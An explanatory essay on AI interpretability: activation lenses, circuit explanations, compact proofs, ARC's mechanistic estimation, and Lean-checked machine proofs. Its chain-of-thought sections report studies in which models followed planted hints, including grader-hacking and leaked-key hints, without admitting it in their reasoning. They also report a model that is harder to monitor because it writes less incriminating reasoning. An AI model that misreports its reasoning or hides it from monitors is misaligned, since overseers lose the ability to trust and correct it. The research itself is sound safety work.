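In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that works on ordinary models and looks only for internal activity that the model could put into words. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents it for general readers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the full paper. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity affects the chance that the model will produce a given word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these measurements over 1,000 prompts to get a pattern of activity for every word in the vocabulary. The lens lists the words whose patterns are strongest at a given moment.

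In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". These look like the steps of a derivation, although the model's output was only the sentence about the painting. Their order suggests that the model subtracted two from nine, but doesn't prove it. An engineer could check by replacing "nine" with "sixteen" inside the network and seeing whether "seven" becomes "fourteen".

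The researchers made this kind of replacement in a simpler task, asking the model to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern at every position in the text, it answered "Rugby". Across many swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They also recorded the model's full activity for various concepts and split it into a part that a few lens patterns could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. What the model can report therefore depends on a small part of its activity.

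The same finding limits what the lens can recover. The lens patterns accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, and a network can use a property without its name appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked the model to continue a story set in the past, it chose past-tense verbs, but "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the story took place. A lender who found no word for an applicant's district therefore could not conclude that the district had played no part. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

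Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the same model. *J-Space*, a write-up by the outside company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open-weights model.

### Explanatory faithfulness and human understanding

A surrogate tree with 100% fidelity gives the network's output for every input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. They want mechanistic interpretability to achieve explanatory faithfulness too, which an explanation has to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. They argue that every model has a single ideal explanation of this kind, which research should approximate. For the lending network, "Count the conditions, then subtract the surplus" is explanatorily faithful. "Check whether the applicant meets neither condition" is only behaviourally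 faithful to that network, though it is explanatorily faithful to the shorter formula.

Such an explanation would be of little use if nobody could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but people cannot grasp. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that these are rare or unimportant. The weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the conjecture, and nobody can test it yet because they leave open exactly which systems it covers. They say that the field cannot succeed if the weak form is false.

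The conjecture assumes that people would have concise explanations, tools to aid memory and enough time. Conciseness matters most, since anyone with enough time could follow the full trace. The clock and quotation mark examples suggest that concise explanations can be found. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe their model faithfully, and Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

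### Several accounts of one network

Two results from 2025 also raise doubt about whether there is only one set of steps to recover. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found many circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour, and more than one interpretation of the same circuit.

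The first can happen in a larger lending network. Suppose it runs both earlier formulas side by side, adds their results and approves if the total reaches 1. An engineer who freezes the second half at 0 finds that the first half still makes every decision correctly, and concludes that the network counts conditions. Another engineer freezes the first half and concludes that the network checks whether both conditions are missing. Each half is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because disabling either one changes no decision. Both circuits exist, and running both tests, as Gao and colleagues did, would show each engineer that the circuit they found is not the only one.

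More than one reading is possible even in the original lending network:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, the network counts the conditions the applicant meets (h1) and subtracts the surplus (h2). On another, it computes whether the applicant meets exactly one condition (h1 − 2·h2) and whether she meets both (h2), then adds the two results. Both readings give h1 − h2, and interventions support both. For example, setting "exactly one" to 0 for the applicant with only a guarantor means setting h1 to 0, and the network then refuses her, as the second reading predicts.

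*Evaluating Explanations* describes two studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, whose explanations of the same model both appeared valid but contradicted each other. The model had learned a task from a family that includes modular addition. Wu and colleagues later proposed a fuller explanation and tested it with a compact proof.

Second, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex. They even perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

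The mapping can itself compute the result it appears to find in the network. Suppose a network's first layer only copies x1 and x2. A mapping that returns 1 if either copy is 1 will appear to find the lending decision in that layer, even though the network has not yet combined the two inputs. Interventions will appear to confirm that the decision is there. To change the decision from approve to decline, the mapping sets both copies to 0, and the network then outputs decline.

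One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which are weighted sums and too simple to do much computing themselves. This rules out the copied-inputs example, because no weighted sum of x1 and x2 equals the decision for all four applicants. But the restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that popular methods for finding features already make this assumption. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since both readings in the table are linear.

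Another reply is to count the mapping as part of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* scores explanations by log(accuracy) − complexity and prefers those that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve their score. "The first layer decides" would then have to include the rule that turns copies into decisions, which makes it more complex than "the first layer copies its inputs". This helps only if people agree on how to measure complexity, and the paper lists several measures that can rank explanations differently.

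A more practical test is whether an account correctly predicts new cases. The bracket circuit gave reason to expect mistakes on long lists, which a mapping fitted to known cases does not, and the mistakes occurred. If two accounts make the same predictions for every input and intervention, as in the table, choosing between them may matter no more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice matters when they make different predictions about an untested case.

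### Whether a recovered step is a reason

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without an explanation to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as its track record. They want researchers to believe a model's claim because of the content of its explanation. How far a recovered step can justify such belief depends on the step's content.

The steps of the clock algorithm are theorems of trigonometry, which a mathematician can prove without examining the network. A network that carries out these steps accurately enough gets every sum right, so the steps that cause its answer are also premises from which the answer follows.

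For Dallas, the recovered steps suggest a sound argument: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The network supplies only the premises. A reader can check both in an atlas, and the justification for the answer comes from there. The best evidence that a step is a cause comes from an experiment that made the model state something false. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and the new features caused "Sacramento" just as the old ones had caused "Austin", although Dallas is not in California.

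The "Texas" features also do not entail the output the way a tree's tests do. To entail the next word, the premises would have to include everything that affects it, including the shortcut, the attention layers and the error terms. The quotation-mark circuit comes closer to doing so, because the researchers could disable nearly everything else and still get the right mark.

As in the story of the tank photographs, finding the cause of a network's answer can also give a reason to doubt the answer. The circuit uses the average number of opening brackets to decide whether to close a list with two brackets, but that average doesn't justify the choice. It usually gives the right answer only because most lists are short, so someone who knows the circuit knows not to rely on it for long lists.

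## Turning a recovered mechanism into a proof or an estimate

Gao and colleagues predicted from the bracket circuit that long lists would cause mistakes. Someone who understood a whole network might go further and prove how often it is right without running it on every input.

### A short proof for 20 conditions

Suppose the lender now has 20 yes-or-no conditions, x1 to x20, and approves anyone who meets at least one. The network has the same form as before. If s is the sum of all 20 inputs, then:

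h1 = ReLU(s)

h2 = ReLU(s − 1)

output = h1 − h2

To prove that the network always follows the rule, the lender could run it on every possible input, of which there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A reader who notices that the formula equals the smaller of s and 1 can prove the same thing in a few lines:

- The sum s is a whole number from 0 to 20.
- If s = 0, both hidden values are 0, so the output is 0 and the network declines.
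- If s is at least 1, then h1 = s and h2 = s − 1, so the output is 1 and the network approves.

With 40 conditions, the first proof would take over a trillion runs, while the second would stay the same length. The second proof covers all applicants at once, whereas a sufficient explanation concerns one applicant's output.

The short proof works only for someone who can read the weights. Suppose the network also had a hidden value h3 = ReLU(s − 19) and subtracted it from the output. This value is 1 for an applicant who meets all 20 conditions and 0 for everyone else, so the network would be wrong about exactly one input. A person who saw only outputs would have to try that input to discover the error. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves a related result for transformers, the type of network behind language models.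 Some functions are easy to certify from labelled examples, but certifying the same function can take exponentially many examples once the architecture allows one more attention head and a little extra width.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a trained network works also shortens proofs about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

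The networks' attention layer first gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, the 50 gets over three quarters of their combined weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. They devised 102 proof strategies. In the longest proof, the program runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs.

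A much shorter strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 50, 12, 31, 8, the program checks simpler sequences built from the same numbers, such as 50, 12, 12, 8 and 50, 31, 31, 8. If the network is right on all of them, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

The other 100 strategies save more work by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately. The parts may reach their worst cases on different inputs, so the combined bound can be too pessimistic, as the interval bounds were for h1 and h2. One remedy is to split off the average of a part that varies little and add it to another part before looking for the worst case. Without this trick, the proven accuracy halves:

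| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof is right about the network's structure. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained but guaranteed a lower accuracy. The bounds also depended on the quality of the explanation. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on a number's size gave tighter bounds for networks in which this was closer to the truth.

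Unlike a trace, these proofs show by deduction how often the outputs are correct. This is possible because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. The lender has no such definition of who will repay, so no proof about the weights alone could establish how often the lending network is right about borrowers.

### Errors without a pattern

A trained network rarely matches its explanation exactly. Suppose training leaves each weight on the 20 conditions up to 0.01 too high or too low, and the lender approves when the output is above 0.5. There are 40 such weights, so the output can be off by at most 0.4, and the short proof still works. With 40 conditions and 80 weights, the output can be off by as much as 0.8, and the proof fails. But if the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total error for someone who meets all 40 conditions is typically about 0.05.

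Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless errors because they follow no pattern that a proof could use. The lender could probably make the proof work by adding up the actual errors. In a network that multiplies several weight matrices, the equivalent step is to carry out the multiplication, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrices that determine attention. Replacing the product of these matrices with a simple approximation caused only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

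### Attempts at larger networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to a task for which two earlier research teams had given contradictory explanations. The networks have one hidden layer. They take two shuffles of five objects and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs to check.

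Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in it. It then checks that the real network's scores cannot differ from the idealised ones by enough to erase that margin. A false explanation can make the proven accuracy too low but never too high, so nobody has to trust the explanation. This is why *Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods.

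The verifier ran three times as fast as checking every pair and proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the remaining networks, a low bound might mean that their explanation is incomplete or only that the proof underestimates the accuracy.

In all this work, researchers had to write a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method based on a crosscoder, a learned set of features that describes the activity of many layers at once. The proof follows the features from layer to layer. If the error after one layer is at most e, the error after the next is at most K × e plus any error the next layer adds, where K limits how steeply that layer's output can change. If K = 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound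 is 0.40 after four layers and about 295 after ten.

This method gave informative bounds within single layers of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same unit, and the strongest contributes only 30% of the total on average. Penalising this overlap during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 80%, but made its reconstruction of the model's activity about 20% worse.

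Other proofs concern whether an explanation matches a network, not whether the network is accurate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far an interpretable replacement for part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can depart from the original when the input stays close to a given sentence.

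In an early layer, the guaranteed bound on the gap was about as large as the changes that rewording a sentence causes in the model itself. In later layers it was so large that Ladner and Althoff doubt whether the replacement allows any meaningful interpretation. Retraining one replacement lowered its bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for nearby inputs. Their verifier cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they examined each layer separately.

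### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has the weaker aim of estimating a network's behaviour from its structure without proving that the estimate is close.

Suppose half of all applicants meet each of the lender's 20 conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that someone meets none of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A lender who ran the network on 1,000 random applicants would almost certainly see no refusals and could conclude only that they are rare. The estimate of one in a million requires no runs, but it is not a proof, because the conditions may not be independent. For example, people with high incomes may be more likely to have steady jobs, in which case refusals could be much more common.

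ARC's researchers call this approach the presumption of independence. An estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises its estimate. A heuristic explanation is a collection of arguments for such connections. It is used in place of a proof but does not guarantee its conclusion.

Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls such estimates deductive because they start from the structure of the object being studied. This is a looser sense than in logic, because the estimate can be badly wrong even when the premises are true. For example, Wu estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids by filling each of the nine boxes correctly and treating the rows and columns as independent. This gives about 15,000, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

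### Why a deterministic method can still be inductive

Sampling, the usual inductive way to estimate a network's behaviour, relies on random draws. Wu explains why removing the randomness would not make it deductive.

Suppose a program uses a fixed formula to choose 100 of the lender's 1,048,576 possible inputs. The choices look random, but they are the same every time, so the program's estimate never varies. If the network approves all 100, the program estimates that the network approves everyone. This estimate is an induction, because it assumes that the other 1,048,476 inputs resemble the 100 it tried.

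A deductive estimator with no other information starts by giving each input a 50% chance of approval. The 100 observed approvals raise that to 100% for those inputs but leave it unchanged for the rest, so the overall estimate rises only to 50.005%. The inductive estimate is much closer to the truth here, because the network refuses only one input. Wu acknowledges that inductive arguments are often more convincing. However, if someone points out that the output is the smaller of s and 1, the deductive estimator can give the exact approval rate and the reason for it.

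The traces of those 100 runs do not change this, because they prove only the 100 outputs.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states what the group hopes to achieve. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every network architecture, there is an estimator with the following property. For any setting of the weights, there is an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves, that lets the estimator meet three requirements for every tolerance ε:

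- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples.

For 10,000 samples, ε is 0.01. If a network approves half of all inputs, its output has a variance of 0.25, so the typical error is √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

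The task as stated allows an explanation that just records the right answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error, averaged over all contexts, has to stay within the limit. When there are too many contexts to list an answer for each, the explanation has to describe something the contexts share.

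ARC gives an example of why this might be possible. A network receives 100 yes-or-no inputs, but only ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. Telling 49% from 50% by sampling would take about 10,000 samples. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 inputs do not matter, and the estimator can then run the network on all 1,024 combinations. The explanation does not have to account for the 49%, because the estimator calculates it.

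The principle is not yet precise enough to prove, since ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also doesn't guarantee explanations that a person could read. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be as long as the networks and possibly as incomprehensible. A person would then have to rely on the estimator, much as a reliabilist relies on a well-tested process, although the estimator would derive its estimates from the network's structure.

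An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Under a second version of the principle, a program can therefore build the explanation while the network trains, in about as much time as the training takes.

### Untrained networks of width 256

ARC's researchers have outperformed sampling at estimating the average output of untrained networks with random weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). (The first author is Wilson Wu, who also led the work on shuffles, not Gabriel Wu.) Their main test used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and random inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

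The method calculates how activity is distributed at each layer of the network instead of running inputs through it. If the sum entering a ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from a thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.018. Each unit in the next layer adds up 256 such outputs, and this sum also roughly follows a bell curve, so the same calculation can be repeated there. To correct for the approximation, the method also tracks cumulants, which describe how units vary together and how far their activity departs from a bell curve.

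The best versions took about 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same mean squared error, and sometimes even fewer. For example, sampling needs 10,000 runs to get the error down to one ten-thousandth of the output's variance. With a hundredfold reduction, the same accuracy would take only as many operations as 100 runs.

The advantage was greater for rare events. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples require. A sample of that size would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

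The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. The saving was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers have not optimised the program for real hardware.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, at any fixed depth, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers average performance over random weights and assumes a polynomial activation function, which ReLU is not. The evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments in which they estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples, so confidence in this supposedly deductive method depends partly on induction.

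### Explanations for trained networks

The method works on random networks because their activity stays close to a bell curve. Training can make some departures from that curve important, and an estimator would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to provide this information as "advice" that a program updates after every training step. ARC compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by mathematical induction, and expects the remaining step to be much harder.

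A former ARC researcher has published several objections to this plan. One is that a network's behaviour may depend on facts that nothing inside the network explains. For example, a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appeared together in its training data. An explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it won't show why the model behaves well or whether the model will continue to do so.

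ARC's researchers now reply that an explanation should account for everything a network computes and leave only facts about the data unexplained, preferably simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explanation should derive it from simpler facts.

Another objection is that a program looking for the deepest explanation might never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity causes both, the program might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory. ARC answers that the explanation needs to cover only the structure that training put into the network. As in the example of the 49%, the estimator can work out the remaining details when someone asks about them.

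This answer assumes a method for trained networks, which ARC does not yet have. In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

ARC plans to start with networks whose tasks have exact definitions, such as formal mathematics, so that explanations don't have to assume facts about the outside world. A researcher there has conceded that any realistic use will eventually have to deal with such facts. For a lending network, the explanation would have to include the fact that borrowers with a guarantor usually repaid. The estimator could then calculate the network's accuracy if that remained true, but it couldn't predict whether it would.

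## Reasoning and proofs that a model writes out

Many language models now write out a line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often looks like a deduction, because each line seems to follow from the ones before it and the last line gives the answer. An applicant could read it about as easily as a path through a decision tree, without examining the model's weights or circuits.

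The tests on a decision tree's path entail its output, and they are also the tests the program ran to reach it. The steps in a model's chain of thought may not entail its answer, and the model may not have used them to produce it, so a reader has to check each of these separately.

### Steps that support an answer and steps that produce it

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with several heuristics at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. These steps prove that the answer is 95, but they are not how Haiku found it. Haiku's training text contains many descriptions of the schoolbook method, so it could learn to describe that method without learning to use it.

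Researchers can also create such cases on purpose. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes giving models the correct answer and asking for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that leads to it. The steps may be flawless, but the model did not get the answer from them because it already had the answer.

Conversely, written steps can produce an answer without supporting it. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6 and writes that 10 × 6 is 60, that 7 × 6 is 48, and that the total is 108. An engineer changes the 48 to 42 and lets the model continue, and it now answers 102. The written steps evidently do produce the answer, but they don't support 108, because 7 × 6 is 42.

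Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Steps can be faithful without being correct, and vice versa, so faithfulness is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that its overall measures of unfaithfulness were not consistently linked to wrong answers, although models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers.

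### Planting a hint

Something in the question can affect the answer by way of the written reasoning, which the model reads back as it goes, or it can affect the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the direct route a shortcut. The usual test for one has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
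3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as an influence.
4. Read the reasoning behind the new answer to see whether it admits using the hint.

In a typical failure, the answer changes to match the hint while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six types of hint. Their main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models came to use them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

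Young repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning admitted this in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

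| Type of hint | What the model read | Changed answers | Share that admitted the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question list this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
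| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth type contained no text. It moved the target answer to the first position, which changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning disclosed 39% of hints in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for disclosure explain the difference. Young's study also shows how much the standard matters when two methods score the same reasoning. One method counted any mention of the professor as disclosure, and 97.3% of the answers changed by sycophancy hints passed. The other used a separate model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion, and 53.9% passed. "The professor says B, but let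 me work it out" would pass the first method and probably fail the second.

Some of the changed answers may also be coincidences. Suppose adding any sentence, even an irrelevant one, changes the model's answer to 6% of questions, all of them close calls, and the new answers are spread evenly over the other three options. The model then switches to the hinted option in 2% of questions by chance, and in those cases the hint's content had no influence that the reasoning should have mentioned.

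*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler kind of influence on 15 models. Each question was about a contested issue, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received information about the user's political or ethical views. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files.

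When their answers agreed with the user, all 15 models were more likely to write that they were tailoring the answer if the user's views came as a summary rather than as raw material, and if the views came in the user's message rather than through a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Chance agreement might explain some of this gap. Each issue had only two sides, and answers agreed with the user just 43% to 58% of the time, so some of them probably agreed by chance. If views that arrive through a tool have less influence, more of the agreement in those cases would be chance, and the models would have no tailoring to report when it was.

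Gema and colleagues point out that their test shows whether a decision to tailor the answer appears in the reasoning, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. To test for causation, an engineer has to change the written steps, as in the 17 × 6 example.

### When a model needs its written steps

Suppose a lender asks a model to add up an applicant's 40 debts and compare the total with her income. A model that cannot do this in one pass has to write down running totals and read them back. Those totals are then part of the computation, much as h1 and h2 are in the lending network, and a reader who finds a mistake in one has found a likely cause of a wrong answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which observed that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Reading chains of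 thought works best in these cases, because steps on which the answer depends are much harder to leave out than a professor's opinion, which a model can use without working anything out.

A reader can't always tell which steps those are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, and the later steps look just like the earlier ones.

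Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written reasoning can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. The hint tests support the claim that it is not sufficient, since a reader who sees only a tidy argument cannot tell that a hint decided the answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that an account can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network's computation runs along many routes at once, so any short text about it has to leave most of them out. They found that chains of thought that failed the hint test often passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could use more computation.

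The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a reader who is given an account that omits the most important factor. If a note from the branch manager made a model refuse an applicant, but the model's written reasoning discusses only her income, every sentence in it could be true and she would still contest the wrong reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has better control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

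### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a reader can ignore where the steps came from, because the steps alone can establish the conclusion. Checking them all is difficult, but a computer can do it if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author states it exactly and then supplies the proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms, from definitions or from results that Lean has already accepted. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place. Lean lets the work continue but warns that the proof has a gap. When OpenAI published proofs of ten open problems in August 2026, Quartz reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry".

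The short proof about the lender's 20 conditions could be written in Lean. It proves that ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is the smaller of s and 1 for every whole number s ≥ 0, treating s = 0 and s ≥ 1 as separate cases. If the author made a sign error in the second case and wrote that ReLU(s − 1) equals s + 1, Lean's kernel would reject the proof because that line does not follow from the earlier steps.

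A proof that passes the kernel's check justifies its theorem even if a network found it by guessing, because the check depends only on the proof. In Duede's knot example, mathematicians had to supply the proof, but here the network can write it too. Readers still don't have to trust the network, though they do have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and Lean's axioms. Some of that trust is empirical, as with the four-colour theorem, but it concerns one small program that many people have tested on other proofs.

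### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

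The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026).

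When a result has a Lean proof, the kernel checks the steps, so a mathematician can concentrate on what the theorem states. Otherwise, someone has to follow the whole argument or rely on the model's track record, which is still hard to judge. Three of 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or about 0.4%, but this counts only errors found within a day, so the true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher.

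At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that still only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was concerned about the rest, which Lean had not checked. He expected most of the work to be right or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

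A Lean proof also doesn't make a result new, important or easy to understand. Infobae mentions a mathematician who could not follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If the proof passed Lean's kernel, he would know that the theorem is true, but this wouldn't help him see why, much as the trace of a large network doesn't help a reader see why the network reached its conclusion.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

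The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement matches what they wanted to prove, and a mismatch can be easy to miss. Suppose a lender wants to prove that the score x1 + x2 − 1 is never negative. This is false, because an applicant who meets neither condition scores −1. But if the author declares the inputs and the score to be natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 and accepts a proof of the claim. The proof is valid for Lean's natural numbers, but the theorem isn't about the score the lender uses.

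In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, as a written paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, the Lean proof could justify the theorem even though nobody has checked the argument in the paper, which people read to learn why the theorem holds.

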